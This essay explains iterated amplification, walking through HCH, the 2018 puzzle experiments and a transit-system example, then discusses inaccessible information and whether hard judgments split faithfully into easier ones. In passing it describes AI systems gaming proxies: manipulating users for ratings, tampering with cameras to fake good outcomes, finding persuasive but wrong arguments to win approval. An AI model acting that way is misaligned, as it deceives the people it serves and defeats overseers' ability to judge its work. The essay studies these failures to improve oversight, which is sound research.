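# Iterated amplification and the evaluation of outcomes that no unaided person can measure

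## The problem iterated amplification was meant to solve, and how it works

Iterated amplification is a method for training an artificial intelligence (AI) system on questions too large for any one person to answer or check. A person splits such a question into smaller ones, copies of the system answer those, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tried it on five artificial puzzles.

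Iterated amplification was intended for work beyond puzzles, such as economic policy, scientific research and the security of large computer networks. The consequences that matter in these fields may take years to appear, or may be scattered across more data than anyone can read. The open question is whether a judge built from many small judgments can assess such consequences, or whether it repeats a bias already in those judgments toward whatever is easy to measure.

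### Where a training signal comes from

A machine learning system improves by adjusting to a measure of how well it is doing, called the training signal. The signal can consist of labels (this image shows a seven) or rewards (the program won the game). The *overseer* is whoever or whatever supplies it by judging the system's output. Most machine learning research starts with a signal already available. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, Christiano and Amodei pointed out that the signal has to come from somewhere, and that a system trained on the wrong one can learn unintended and sometimes dangerous behavior.

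Christiano and colleagues distinguished three sources of training signal. An algorithm can supply the signal when a program can check the goal, as with the score in a game of Go. A human can supply it when no such program exists but a person can do the task or recognize a good performance, as with labeling images or judging whether a car is driving well. They called the third category "beyond human", and their examples are long-term prediction and the design of a transit system. Here a person can neither demonstrate the right behavior nor understand the observations well enough to rate someone else's. Waiting sometimes helps, since one can judge an economic policy by watching growth for several years. But a learning system needs feedback many times, and it would learn very slowly if each round took several years.

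### Proxies and Goodhart's law

When engineers can't measure the goal people care about, they usually use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The 2018 paper gives the example of a system meant to benefit society in the long term. Nobody can measure that benefit directly, but users can report how satisfied they are, and their satisfaction is some evidence that the system is useful. If engineers then train the system to maximize reported satisfaction, it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues cited this as a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

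The reason is statistical. People observe the link between satisfaction and benefit in ordinary products made by ordinary means. An optimizer searches a much wider range of actions and keeps the highest-scoring ones, some of which will raise the score without advancing the goal. A stronger search finds more of these actions. Ajeya Cotra's 2018 essay *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* also warns that the action that maximizes an almost correct proxy can still be disastrous by the standard of what people value.

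In *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 essay on the forum LessWrong, Christiano extended the argument to a whole society. It is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been helped to find out what is true. Reported crimes are likewise easier to measure than crimes prevented, and reported life satisfaction than a good life. Institutions already find the measurable goals easier to pursue, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap, because it works by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well. In his story, companies, police forces and legislatures come to rely on systems that optimize profit, complaint counts and the appearance of solving problems. At first people notice and fix the proxies that go wrong. Then the fixes grow too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate those too, again using an easily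 measured objective. Law enforcement ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Meanwhile people do get richer, informed observers disagree about whether things are going well, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The story describes how things might fail, but its author did not think failure was the most likely outcome. Replying to readers under the username paulfchristiano, he wrote that in his median case people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also explained why the failure would be hard to see. Developers could probably build systems that act so that video of the results looks acceptable to human raters, but the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Noticing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow. In reply, Carl Shulman doubted that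 such a halfway state could last. He thought people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI and undo most of the damage.

People can also catch some bad proxies before they do harm. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimization problems in the late 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up on the method and ate sensibly. The errors in these menus were obvious before he ate anything, but Christiano was worried about proxies whose failures take years to appear.

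### The procedure

Iterated amplification is meant to replace the proxy with a better overseer. It has two basic parts, a human expert H and a model X that answers questions. H can call on several copies of X to help judge or answer a hard question. Together, H and those copies form an *amplified overseer*, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify^H(X). H's main job is *decomposition*, which means splitting a question into subquestions and combining their answers. Each answer to a subquestion is a *component judgment*, made by a person or a model that sees only part of the problem.

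In the 2018 version, training runs four processes side by side.

1. The trainers draw a question Q from a chosen pool. H asks a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H asks another. After a fixed number of these H writes a final answer A, and the trainers save the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H′, trains on the transcripts to predict what H does: which subquestion H asks next, and what answer H gives after reading the subanswers.
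3. H′ then stands in for H. The composite Amplify^H′(X) works through a much larger number of questions, and the trainers record each question with its answer.
4. X trains on those pairs, so that it learns to go straight from Q to A.

H′ is meant to save the expert's time. It has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far less data than learning the whole task. It has to keep training because X's subanswers change as X does, and H will respond differently to good subanswers than to bad ones.

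The fourth process is *distillation*, which trains a single model to reproduce in one step what the assisted overseer reached in many. Engineers now use the word mostly for training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, which cheaply reproduces most or all of the stronger model's performance, according to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. In iterated amplification, X learns to imitate a stronger system made up of H and several copies of X.

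At first X answers at random, so H gets no help and can answer only the questions a person can answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then give X easy subquestions and so answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. X keeps improving as long as Amplify^H(X) does better than X alone. Christiano and colleagues stressed that this is a weak requirement, since even if ten copies working together did only 10% better than one, X would still have something better than itself to learn from. The copies need not work in parallel, and they don't work against one another as human colleagues sometimes do. But the whole method depends on people being able to divide hard questions usefully, which critics have disputed.

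OpenAI named a second assumption, that people can do very small instances of the task. To defend a network, a person might consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two might interact. At a lower level, someone has to judge whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. If people can do both the splitting and the smallest pieces, their judgments on small tasks can be combined into a training signal for the large one, without anyone having to take in the whole. Given a hundred-page design document and a question about its largest risks, H can look at a few passages and send out subquestions that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the text.

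Iterated amplification closely resembles AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. In AlphaZero, a search process improves on a neural network's raw guesses, and the network then trains to match the search. But the rules of Go determine who has won, while iterated amplification has no such outside objective. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits the question and weighs the pieces, so X also learns any values or blind spots in how H does this.

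After training, the trainers discard the tree of subquestions. X may reach its answers quite differently from H, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient. However, X then gives its answer without the subanswers that would support it. To inspect the reasoning, an overseer has to run the amplified version again, which produces new reasoning that X may never have followed.

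### A worked example: powers of a permutation

The simplest of the five puzzles concerns permutations. A permutation σ shuffles a set of objects, sending each to some place in the set. Suppose σ acts on the numbers 1 to 8 and sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1 (the other three numbers do not matter). σ^k(x) is the place where x ends up after k applications of σ. The puzzle is to find σ^12(1).

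H can look up a single application of σ at any time and always gets the correct value. For higher powers H uses two rules:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Applying σ^6 twice gives σ^12, so to find σ^12(1), H first asks X for σ^6(1). If X has learned sixth powers, it returns 4. H then asks for σ^6(4), gets 2, and gives 2 as the final answer. Applying σ twelve times by hand also gives 2. Training X on the pair "σ^12(1), 2" and many others like it continues until X can compute twelfth powers without help.

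X learned sixth powers in the same way. A sixth power is a third power applied twice, so σ^6(1) is 4, because σ^3(1) is 7 and σ^3(7) is 4. H can compute a third power alone with three lookups. Training therefore moves up in stages, starting with squares and cubes, then powers from 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to the puzzle's highest range, 32 to 63. At every stage H breaks the problem down by only one level. If H computed σ^32(x) using only lookups, it would need 32 of them, and each further doubling of the exponent would double that number.

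The example also shows how errors compound. To get σ^12 right, the composite needs two correct sixth powers. If X gets 99% of sixth powers right and its mistakes are independent, the composite will be right about 98% of the time on twelfth powers, and X, which only imitates the composite, will do a little worse than that. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in their training curves. The composite at each depth was slightly less accurate than X at the depth below, and X was always less accurate than the composite it was imitating. The losses stayed small in this puzzle, but its decomposition is exactly right at every step, so only X's own errors could compound.

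### HCH, the idealized limit

Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that X matched Amplify^H(X) on every question. X would then answer as H would with the help of X, whose answers are in turn those of H with the help of X, and so on without end. Christiano had described this object in 2016 and called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH*, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh himself would answer it if he had the machine. In symbols:

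HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, when H may put further questions to HCH.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, a model that gives the same answers as a person, H, who can consult it. HCH can be pictured as a tree of people, each a copy of H working on a small piece of the question. If each person asks ten subquestions and the questions go five levels down, the tree contains 111,111 people.

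Nobody can build HCH. Hubinger notes that reaching it exactly would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. A reader of Christiano's post similarly pointed out that each level of the recursion needs its own round of training, and the limit has infinitely many levels. HCH is useful as a target for analysis because if it would misjudge a question, a flawless run of iterated amplification will misjudge it too, and no improvement in the machine learning will help. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise version he had of a person's enlightened judgment, but also said it had plenty of problems. HCH is limited by its definition, since it consists of people thinking, with whatever they can look up, and none of the 111,111 people has seen how the future turns out.

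### An answer to imitate, or a reward to maximize

Trainers can use the amplified overseer's output in two ways, and the choice matters a lot when outcomes are hard to observe.

One way to train X is to have it copy the answers Amplify^H(X) would give, as in the permutation puzzle. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification, and HCH is its limit.

The overseer can also act as a judge. X produces an answer, a plan or a design, the overseer scores it, and X learns to maximize the score. Hubinger calls this version approval-based amplification. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they suspected that many important applications would require training X with a reward function learned from Amplify^H(X).

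The limit is then generally no longer HCH. Hubinger works out that it is a tree in which people alternate with models, the newest models at the top. Each model tries to win the approval of a person below it, who judges with the help of an older model. A guarantee about such a tree is much harder to come by, because one has to reason about whatever an approval-seeking model might do, at every level. (HCH does come back if the score only measures how close X's answer is to what the person would have said before seeing it, but then X is in effect imitating again.)

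The case for maximizing approval is that people often recognize good ideas they could never have produced, so a model that searches for approval may find considerations that would not have occurred to any copy of H. The same search may also find arguments that sound convincing and are wrong. Hubinger notes that if a bad idea soon proves useless, people can notice and correct the training, but if this takes a very long time, approval-based training will look better than it is until then. Such delays are normal with long-run consequences, so a trainer who wants to use an amplified overseer as a reward has to trust it to catch errors that will not become apparent until much later. A model trained by imitation only copies the overseer's mistakes, whereas one trained to maximize approval searches for more of them, so the problem of proxies recurs with the overseer's approval as the proxy.

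### The 2018 experiments

The permutation puzzle was one of five. In each, the model received a large set of facts, such as a graph or a table of function values, and had to answer questions about them.

| Puzzle | Question | How the procedure splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications of σ? | Halve the exponent and apply the result twice | 7,000 |
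| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a chain of definitions? | Evaluate the two variables that define x, then look up the function | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings that match a pattern? | Replace the first wildcard by 0, then by 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
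| Shortest path | How far is it from one vertex to another? | Find the first vertex on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles. It needed at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning, and about twice the computation per question because the composite had to generate the answers for X to learn from. The researchers aimed to match supervised learning and did not expect to beat it, since it had direct access to the correct answers.

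Amplification needed at least several hundred times fewer calls to the expert than supervised learning would have. Supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples, far too many for a human specialist to write, while amplification called the decomposition procedure between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. Christiano and colleagues expected the general pattern to hold for realistic tasks, reasoning that splitting a problem is never harder than solving it unaided, but they also expected those tasks to require many more calls.

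Shortest path is the most instructive of the five tasks because its decomposition includes a way to improve X's answers. To find the first step from x to y, H takes X's current suggestion and a second candidate, either another suggestion from X or a random neighbor of x. H checks that both are neighbors of x, asks X which is nearer to y, and keeps that one. Early in training, the suggestions are worthless and H is choosing among random neighbors. Later the comparisons improve, and X's suggestions improve with them. No one ever gives X a correct distance. The process is grounded in a few facts that H can check for certain, above all whether an edge joins two given vertices.

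Every puzzle comes with facts of this kind, and the paper calls questions about them primitive questions. H immediately receives the correct answer to a primitive question, without going through X. Every chain of subquestions therefore ends in something H can look up, and the supplied facts determine the right answer.

The experiments involved no human. H was a hand-coded algorithm, written by people who already knew how to split each puzzle, and correct answers existed for every puzzle, which made the comparison with supervised learning possible. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion was likely to appear among them, which a designer would have to arrange carefully for a real task. They acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would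 produce. The experiments do show that the training loop can be stable. X can learn from a changing target, with no external objective to stabilize it, and perform almost as well as a model trained on the correct answers. There was reason to doubt this beforehand, and the rest of the idea would not have been worth pursuing if it were false.

### Comparing two transit systems

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues sketched an example of the kind of task they cared about, in which a city wants to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better.

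"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" considers two ordinary ways to train an AI system to evaluate transit systems and finds both inadequate. One is to imitate people's judgments, which may be very far from the best available. The other is to gather data on how transit systems fare over the long term and train a system to predict it, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. The supervised learners in the paper's puzzles needed tens of millions of examples, far more than the number of transit systems in the world.

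Iterated amplification would have a person divide the comparison instead. The sketch begins with three subquestions and takes the first two further:

- Which design is more useful? This calls for finding the routes and groups of users that each design serves well or badly, and what matters most to each of them, such as reliability or cost. It calls for a forecast of capacity and likely usage, which starts from current usage, corrects for measurement problems and extrapolates trends. It also calls for estimates of delays, average speeds, waiting times and the cost of getting passengers from the last stop to their door.
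- Which design costs more? Construction costs can start from comparable projects and an estimate of how this one differs. Maintenance divides into categories. Non-financial costs include the effect on the landscape and the use of space in the city, the disruption from building work, and the social consequences of the system. Someone also has to decide how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, with the help of interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and the public's own preference for having things sooner.
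- What risks or other problems does each design carry? The sketch goes no further here than an instruction to search for them, so that people can evaluate them more carefully.

A copy of X would answer each of the smaller questions, and a person would combine the answers, at first alone and later with help from X. For training, it is enough that someone who has read these answers compares the designs better than someone who has not, even if the division into smaller questions is inefficient or incomplete.

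The questions at the bottom differ in kind. Looking up current usage and interest rates is similar to the lookups in the permutation puzzle. Construction costs are estimates based on past cases. Likely usage is a forecast, and the forecaster will not learn for years whether it was accurate. How much to weigh costs in the distant future against costs today, and how much risk to accept, are partly questions of values. Christiano and colleagues wanted X to learn these value judgments from the way people combine the subanswers, while also learning the factual side of the task.

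They noted that if an outside measure of quality existed, nobody would need a person to propose such a division, because an AI system could search for whatever predictor worked best. Without such a measure, the decomposition defines the task, and a consequence that nobody in the tree asks about has no influence on the verdict. The sketch lists delays, speeds, waiting times and last-mile costs separately, but "Identify social consequences of the transit system" is a single line under non-financial costs. The proportions of a one-page illustration shouldn't be given much weight. But if H divided the question that way in actual training, X would learn to compare transit systems that way, and the ten-year figures that might correct it would come long after the training was over.

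## Four ways an outcome can be hard to measure

The ten-year wait for data is only one of the things that make it hard to say which transit system is better. An outcome can be hard to measure for at least four different reasons, and extra component judgments help much more with some of them than with others:

- Size: there is more material than one person can go through.
- Delay: the effects arrive after the decision, or after the training is over.
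- Hidden facts: none of the available observations shows the fact that matters.
- Unsettled values: people know what will happen, but they have not worked out what would count as good.

Most real outcomes involve several of these difficulties at once, but each is easier to understand in a case without the other three.

### One difficulty at a time

Fact-checking a long text is hard almost entirely because of its size, since the library already holds all the answers and everyone agrees on what a false date is. Jason Wei notes in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it. If a book has 10,000 statements and a reader can look up any one of them in five minutes, one person would need more than 800 hours to count the false ones, while a hundred people could finish in a long working day.

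The five puzzles in the 2018 experiments were also hard to evaluate only because of their size, since H could look up any basic fact and nobody disputes what the shortest path through a graph is. Success on them is therefore evidence about size, but not about delay, hidden facts or values.

Another of Wei's examples, with a small change, is a pure case of delay. Anyone can propose in a few seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to verify whether this diet benefits a general population. Suppose researchers agree to judge the diet by deaths over twenty years, and randomly assign volunteers either to it or to their usual food. Comparing the two groups' death rates after twenty years would settle the question, but hiring more staff would not produce those rates any sooner.

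An outcome can be hard to measure because the relevant facts are hidden. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The same problem can arise when someone uses a single camera to check whether a room is empty right now. There is very little to look at, nothing to wait for and no dispute about what "empty" means. But if the camera is replaying old footage, the picture is the same whether or not the room is empty, so studying it more closely doesn't help.

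Unsettled values can make an outcome hard to measure even when all the facts are known. Suppose a city knows exactly what two new bus routes would do. One would save each of 20,000 commuters two minutes a day. The other would let 300 people without cars reach a hospital that they can't reach now. Another study wouldn't help the council compare the routes, because it hasn't decided how to weigh small benefits to many people against a large benefit to a few.

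### All four at once

In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues included a line about identifying the social consequences of each design. This would be hard to do even for one poor district that a new rail line would connect to the city center. The relevant records are large, covering millions of trips and thousands of households. Rents, shops and schools would take a decade or more to adjust. Ridership figures leave out people who stay at home because no service exists, and nobody records the trips they would have made. If rents rise, so that some tenants leave and better-off ones arrive, people will disagree about whether the district has improved.

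Waiting removes only part of the difficulty. After ten years the city has data on the system it built, but judging which of the two designs is better also requires knowing how the district would have fared under the other one. That fact stays hidden however long the city waits. Other cities can provide evidence about it, but someone has to judge how much their differences from this city matter.

Wei's account of what makes a task easy to verify overlaps with these four difficulties. He thinks that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on it, and he lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A transit system has almost none of these properties.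 Wei adds that people can often make checking easier by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a set of test cases. This works well when the difficulty is size, because someone has already gone through the material, but nobody can write an answer key for results that are ten years away.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano proposed a definition that is mainly relevant to hidden facts and delay. He wanted to know which information people can get out of a trained model, and described two mechanisms.

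One mechanism is direct checking, which makes X accessible if a person can check it given other accessible information. People can check a claim about what Alice will do, but not a claim about what she is thinking. By randomizing, an experimenter can also check, with some chance of error, what Alice would do under a given condition. This doesn't work for conditions nobody can create, such as the same city with the other transit system. Christiano acknowledged that some things are merely harder to check than others, and simplified by asking whether anyone could test a claim even once during training.

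The other mechanism is transfer. If the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides information Y, which nobody trained it to provide, then Y is also accessible.

Information is *accessible* if people can check it directly or reach it through a chain of checks and transfers that starts from things they can check directly. All other information is *inaccessible*. Two claims don't become accessible just by supporting each other. If a company's accounts are right, the auditor who signed them is probably honest, and if the auditor is honest, the accounts are probably right, but neither claim is accessible unless people can establish one of them independently.

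Christiano later gave a version that he called more formal but less correct. It treats a piece of information as a function f that takes a possible world and returns the answer to some question in that world. A function f* is accessible if someone can check a claimed value of f* with the help of oracles, devices that always answer correctly, for other accessible functions. It is also accessible if there is an encoding R, which gives each question a code R(f), and some code r*, such that

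the simplest function that sends R(f) to f(real world) for every accessible f also sends r* to f*(real world).

In other words, the answer to an uncheckable question is also accessible if the question can be phrased so that the simplest rule that gets all the accessible questions right gets this one right too.

Christiano's candidate examples pair something accessible with something that may not be, such as what Alice will say and what she is thinking. Anyone can read a bank statement, but how much money the customer really has depends on who controls the account and what would happen if the customer tried to spend the money. Coughing is easier to observe than what is happening in the immune system, and senators' votes are easier to observe than their alliances. Nearly all the pairs concern hidden facts. None is about an outcome that is hard to measure because of its size, which makes sense,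 because a long chain of checks can still be carried out step by step. The pairs also leave out values, though Christiano wrote elsewhere in the essay that working out what people really care about may take a long period of reflection, so the answer may be inaccessible now.

Only one pair concerns delay, contrasting what will happen tomorrow with what will happen in a year. Nobody can check a prediction about the distant future during training, so such a prediction can be accessible only through transfer. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might generalize to the next month or year. If the simplest way to predict the next day were a fully accurate physical simulation, then running the same simulation for longer might give the answer. Christiano called this kind of transfer "kind of dicey" and said he did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible. He was more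 pessimistic about Alice's thoughts. A good predictor of her words may well need a working model of her thinking, but it would need extra machinery to describe that thinking, and predicting her words never requires such a description.

### Does an unverified transfer help?

A reader of the essay objected to counting transfer at all. The reader asked why a model's answers to uncheckable questions should be called accessible, since the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly might give misleading answers to the rest. Christiano replied that a model does not make the weight of Neptune accessible by outputting "100 kilograms". Transfer counts only if it produces the correct weight, or at least answers that are evidence about the weight.

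The reader accepted this but thought it made the definition much less useful. If nobody knows that the model has transferred correctly, nobody has a reason to trust it, even when it is right. Without a strong guarantee of robustness, everything obtained through transfer would be suspect, and the correct answer would be inaccessible in practice because no one could tell it from an incorrect one.

Both seem right, because they address different questions. Christiano's definition sorts facts by whether a model would report them, while the reader is asking whether a person could justifiably rely on the report. An overseer who has to score a transit plan today needs an answer to the reader's question. A later explainer, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, includes this concern in its rough definition, which covers anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. It also suggests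 a partial remedy, checking one model against another that people already trust. In its example, one extrapolates the predictions of a trusted short-term weather forecaster to test a long-term hurricane forecaster. This helps if the short-term forecaster has a long record, but that record covers short-term forecasts, and someone still has to decide how far to extrapolate from it.

### Flint's reply

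Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example from astronomy. In a world that has machine learning but has not discovered Newton's laws, researchers train a model on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and it then predicts their later positions accurately. The researchers also want to know why the planets move as they do. They can train the model to output an explanation with each prediction, and reward it for accurate predictions and for short, plausible explanations. But they don't know the laws, so they can't compare the explanation with the truth, and they may end up with a model that outputs what they find plausible.

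Flint accepted the argument and took it further than Christiano had. He saw it as a strong general case against what he called the black-box approach, in which engineers define a wide range of possible systems, set up an evaluation, and search for a system that scores well. He thought this was a strange way to make things, like running a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of every shape and another returns only a score for each. Flint believed that one has to look inside a model and understand how it works to find out whether it is honest.

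The dispute was over Christiano's description of the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization skeptical of making machine learning safe. He had called it despair combined with the hope of finding some other way to produce powerful AI. Flint replied that design is already a familiar alternative, and an older one than search. Engineers designed airplanes, railroads, microwaves and solar panels from an understanding of why they would work, and used search for some components at most.

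Christiano agreed that this record gives some reason for hope, but replied that in AI, search was badly outperforming design and there was no history of competitive designs to imitate. He was more optimistic about a future in which AI systems do the designing, and meanwhile saw his job as preparing for the case where people keep using search. Another commenter, who worked on hand-coded and legible learning algorithms, reported that inaccessible information remains a very hard problem there too. This seems the more serious difficulty for Flint, because a designer may understand every part of a learning system at the start, but once the system has processed a library of text, much of the information it contains will have come from that text.

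One reader also doubted the astronomical example. People predicted the positions of heavenly bodies long before Newton, so a model that predicts well need not contain the law of gravity. If this is right, the researchers sometimes can't extract the hidden fact because it isn't in the model. The model may also contain nothing about how the district would have fared with the other rail line.

### What more component judgments can add

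When an outcome is hard to measure because of its size, more component judgments help directly. Each additional fact-checker of a long book covers pages that nobody else has read, and their counts can be summed. The main condition is that someone can split the question without first taking in the whole book. This is easy for a count of false statements, but may not be for other questions about the same book.

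The pieces must also be easier to judge than the original question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines this requirement for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Methods such as amplification assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on every piece. The paper predicts that experts will still disagree about some pieces of the hardest research tasks. Splitting is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open to what extent this is true. An error on a single piece can also affect larger conclusions. If someone misjudges how important an experiment is, every overall safety assessment that cites the experiment as evidence may be invalid.

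When an outcome is delayed, component judgments can only improve a prediction of it. Two years into the diet trial, a hundred assistants could record weight and blood pressure, read earlier trials and estimate what the early results imply for deaths by year twenty. Trainers can similarly carry out a decision and show the overseer what happens in the first months. Gathering early results also turns part of the delay problem into a size problem, because there is more evidence to read. But the assistants are working from the same early results, so if blood pressure in year two turns out to be a poor guide to deaths in year twenty, most of them will be wrong together.

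With hidden facts, everything depends on whether the fact has left evidence somewhere. Take the room with the camera, and suppose that an observer begins with even odds that someone is inside. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if someone is inside ÷ probability of the evidence if the room is empty).

If the camera is replaying old footage, the picture is equally likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay even, and a thousand people who watch the footage will learn no more from it than one person would. Suppose one of them thinks of reading the electricity meter, and the reading is four times as likely if someone is inside. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second clue of the same strength, independent of the first, brings them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Dividing the question can help people think of the meter, but it can't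 help if there is no meter or if whoever tampered with the camera also tampered with the meter.

When values are unsettled, component judgments first clear up factual confusion, which may be a large part of the disagreement. The council might find, for example, that the hospital already runs a minibus. If people still disagree about how to weigh the competing interests, one person can look for cases where a proposed principle gives absurd results, and another can check it for contradictions. It is less clear that the rest of moral reflection can be divided this way. Someone who spends a week talking to the patients may come to see the commuters' two minutes differently, and might not be able to put that change into a short answer for someone else to combine with others.

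Even combining judgments requires a value judgment. Suppose two component judges compare plans A and B, and H gives them equal weight. One values an hour of free time at $5 and prefers A by two hours, or $10. The other thinks money is nearly worthless, values an hour at $10,000, and prefers B by one hour. If H averages their preferences in hours, A wins by half an hour. If H averages them in dollars, B wins by $4,995. Christiano discussed the same problem for an AI agent that is unsure what its overseer values and so has to combine the preferences of several possible overseers. He suggested measuring preferences against a yardstick that all the possible overseers value about equally, such as a minute of the user's time plus a small fraction of a day's income. He hoped that a wide range of yardsticks would lead to sensible behavior. Where they lead to very different behavior, he thought people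 would have to look carefully at how they used rewards to train the agent.

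## The assumption that a hard judgment divides faithfully into easier ones

Averaging two judges' preferences can favor one of two plans when the preferences are measured in hours and the other when they are measured in dollars, even though neither judge has made a mistake. Similarly, every subanswer to a factual question can be correct while the combined answer is false, and the overseer may see no sign of the error.

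A decomposition is *faithful* if correct subanswers, combined as prescribed, give the answer that full consideration of the original question would give. Suppose H splits a question Q into n subquestions with correct answers A₁, …, Aₙ, and combines them by a rule g. The decomposition is faithful if

g(A₁, …, Aₙ) = the answer that full consideration of Q would give.

Halving the exponent in the permutation puzzle meets this condition for every permutation and every power, and the proof takes one line. For two transit systems nobody can write down the right-hand side, so anyone who believes that a decomposition is faithful has to argue for it. (For questions about values, full consideration may not lead to a single answer at all.)

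Researchers who study language models also use "faithful" in a different sense, to describe reasoning whose stated steps are the real causes of the model's answer. A model that adds two numbers and reports adding them has reasoned faithfully, even if adding them was the wrong thing to do. Conversely, a distilled model could print a flawless decomposition of a question after reaching its answer by an unrelated shortcut. Inspecting a model's reasoning therefore can't establish that the question was divided well.

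### Four premises, tried on the transit comparison

The assumption that hard judgments divide faithfully combines four premises:

1. Suitable subquestions exist. Each is easier than the original question, and together their answers settle it.
2. The overseer can find them.
3. Whoever answers a subquestion can do so from a small part of the context.
4. Combining the answers loses nothing that matters.

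Some parts of the transit comparison clearly divide into suitable subquestions. The cost of building a line is the cost of its tunnels, stations, track and trains, and each of these is easier to estimate than the total. It is less clear how to divide the question of whether a newcomer could find her way around the network. Lines that each make sense alone can still be baffling together, so asking about one line at a time would miss the problem. One could instead divide the question by journey and have a hundred copies of X each plan one trip as a stranger to the city. This might work quite well. It is hard to show that a question has no good decomposition, because someone may still think of one.

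H has to think of useful subquestions. In the 2018 experiments, programmers wrote the decompositions in advance, so the experiments did not test whether H could do this. Christiano and colleagues suggested that H might delegate even this task to X once X is very sophisticated. That would save H work, and X might well propose questions that H would have missed. However, X would have learned what counts as useful from H's earlier choices, so X may also miss a kind of consequence that H never thought to ask about.

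In the experiments, the restriction on context applied only to H and its imitator H′, which worked from questions and answers alone. X took in the entire set of facts before answering. Christiano and colleagues also removed the part of the network that would have let questions in the same batch influence one another, since different questions were supposed to be independent. Questions about a city often aren't independent. For example, the cost of closing a street for a month depends on which other streets are closed that month. Someone who estimates that cost needs the construction schedule, and H has to know that they need it in order to supply it.

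Recombination can fail even when the questions look sensible and all the answers are right. Suppose that in both designs many passengers change from one line to another at a central station. One train in five on the first line arrives four minutes late, and the rest are on time. Trains on the second line leave punctually every fifteen minutes. Design A allows three minutes for the change and design B allows five. The 2018 sketch puts delays under one subquestion and waiting times under another, so H might learn the average of each and add them:

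| Minutes lost per passenger | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay on the first line | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scheduled wait for the second line | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Sum of the two subanswers | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| What passengers lose on average | 6.0 | 5.0 |

H would choose design A, but passengers would be better off with design B. In design A, a passenger loses three minutes when her train is on time. One time in five it is late, and she misses her connection by a minute, waits fourteen more for the next one, and loses 18 minutes. Her average loss is six minutes. In design B, she makes her connection with a minute to spare even when her train is late, so she always loses five minutes. Design A is worse because of the interaction between delays and tight connections, which neither subquestion covers.

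Someone who has noticed this interaction can easily add a subquestion about missed connections, but the number of possible interactions is large. The first two branches of the sketch end in 17 questions, which form 136 pairs and 680 triples. Most of these don't matter, and copies of X could screen them with far fewer resources than people would need. But a screener has to recognize an interaction from a brief description of two topics, and some interactions involve four or five topics.

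A decomposition can include some protection against bad combinations. In the puzzles, H answered with a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A person comparing transit systems could do the same if two copies of X reported very different ridership figures. But an average delay of 0.8 minutes is consistent with a scheduled wait of three minutes, so a consistency check would not have caught the mistake above.

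### Helping a little and reaching the right answer

Christiano and colleagues defended the deliberately weak claim that assistance from copies of X need only help "at all". Such help is plausible for most questions, but a few true but badly chosen facts can mislead someone whose first impression was right.

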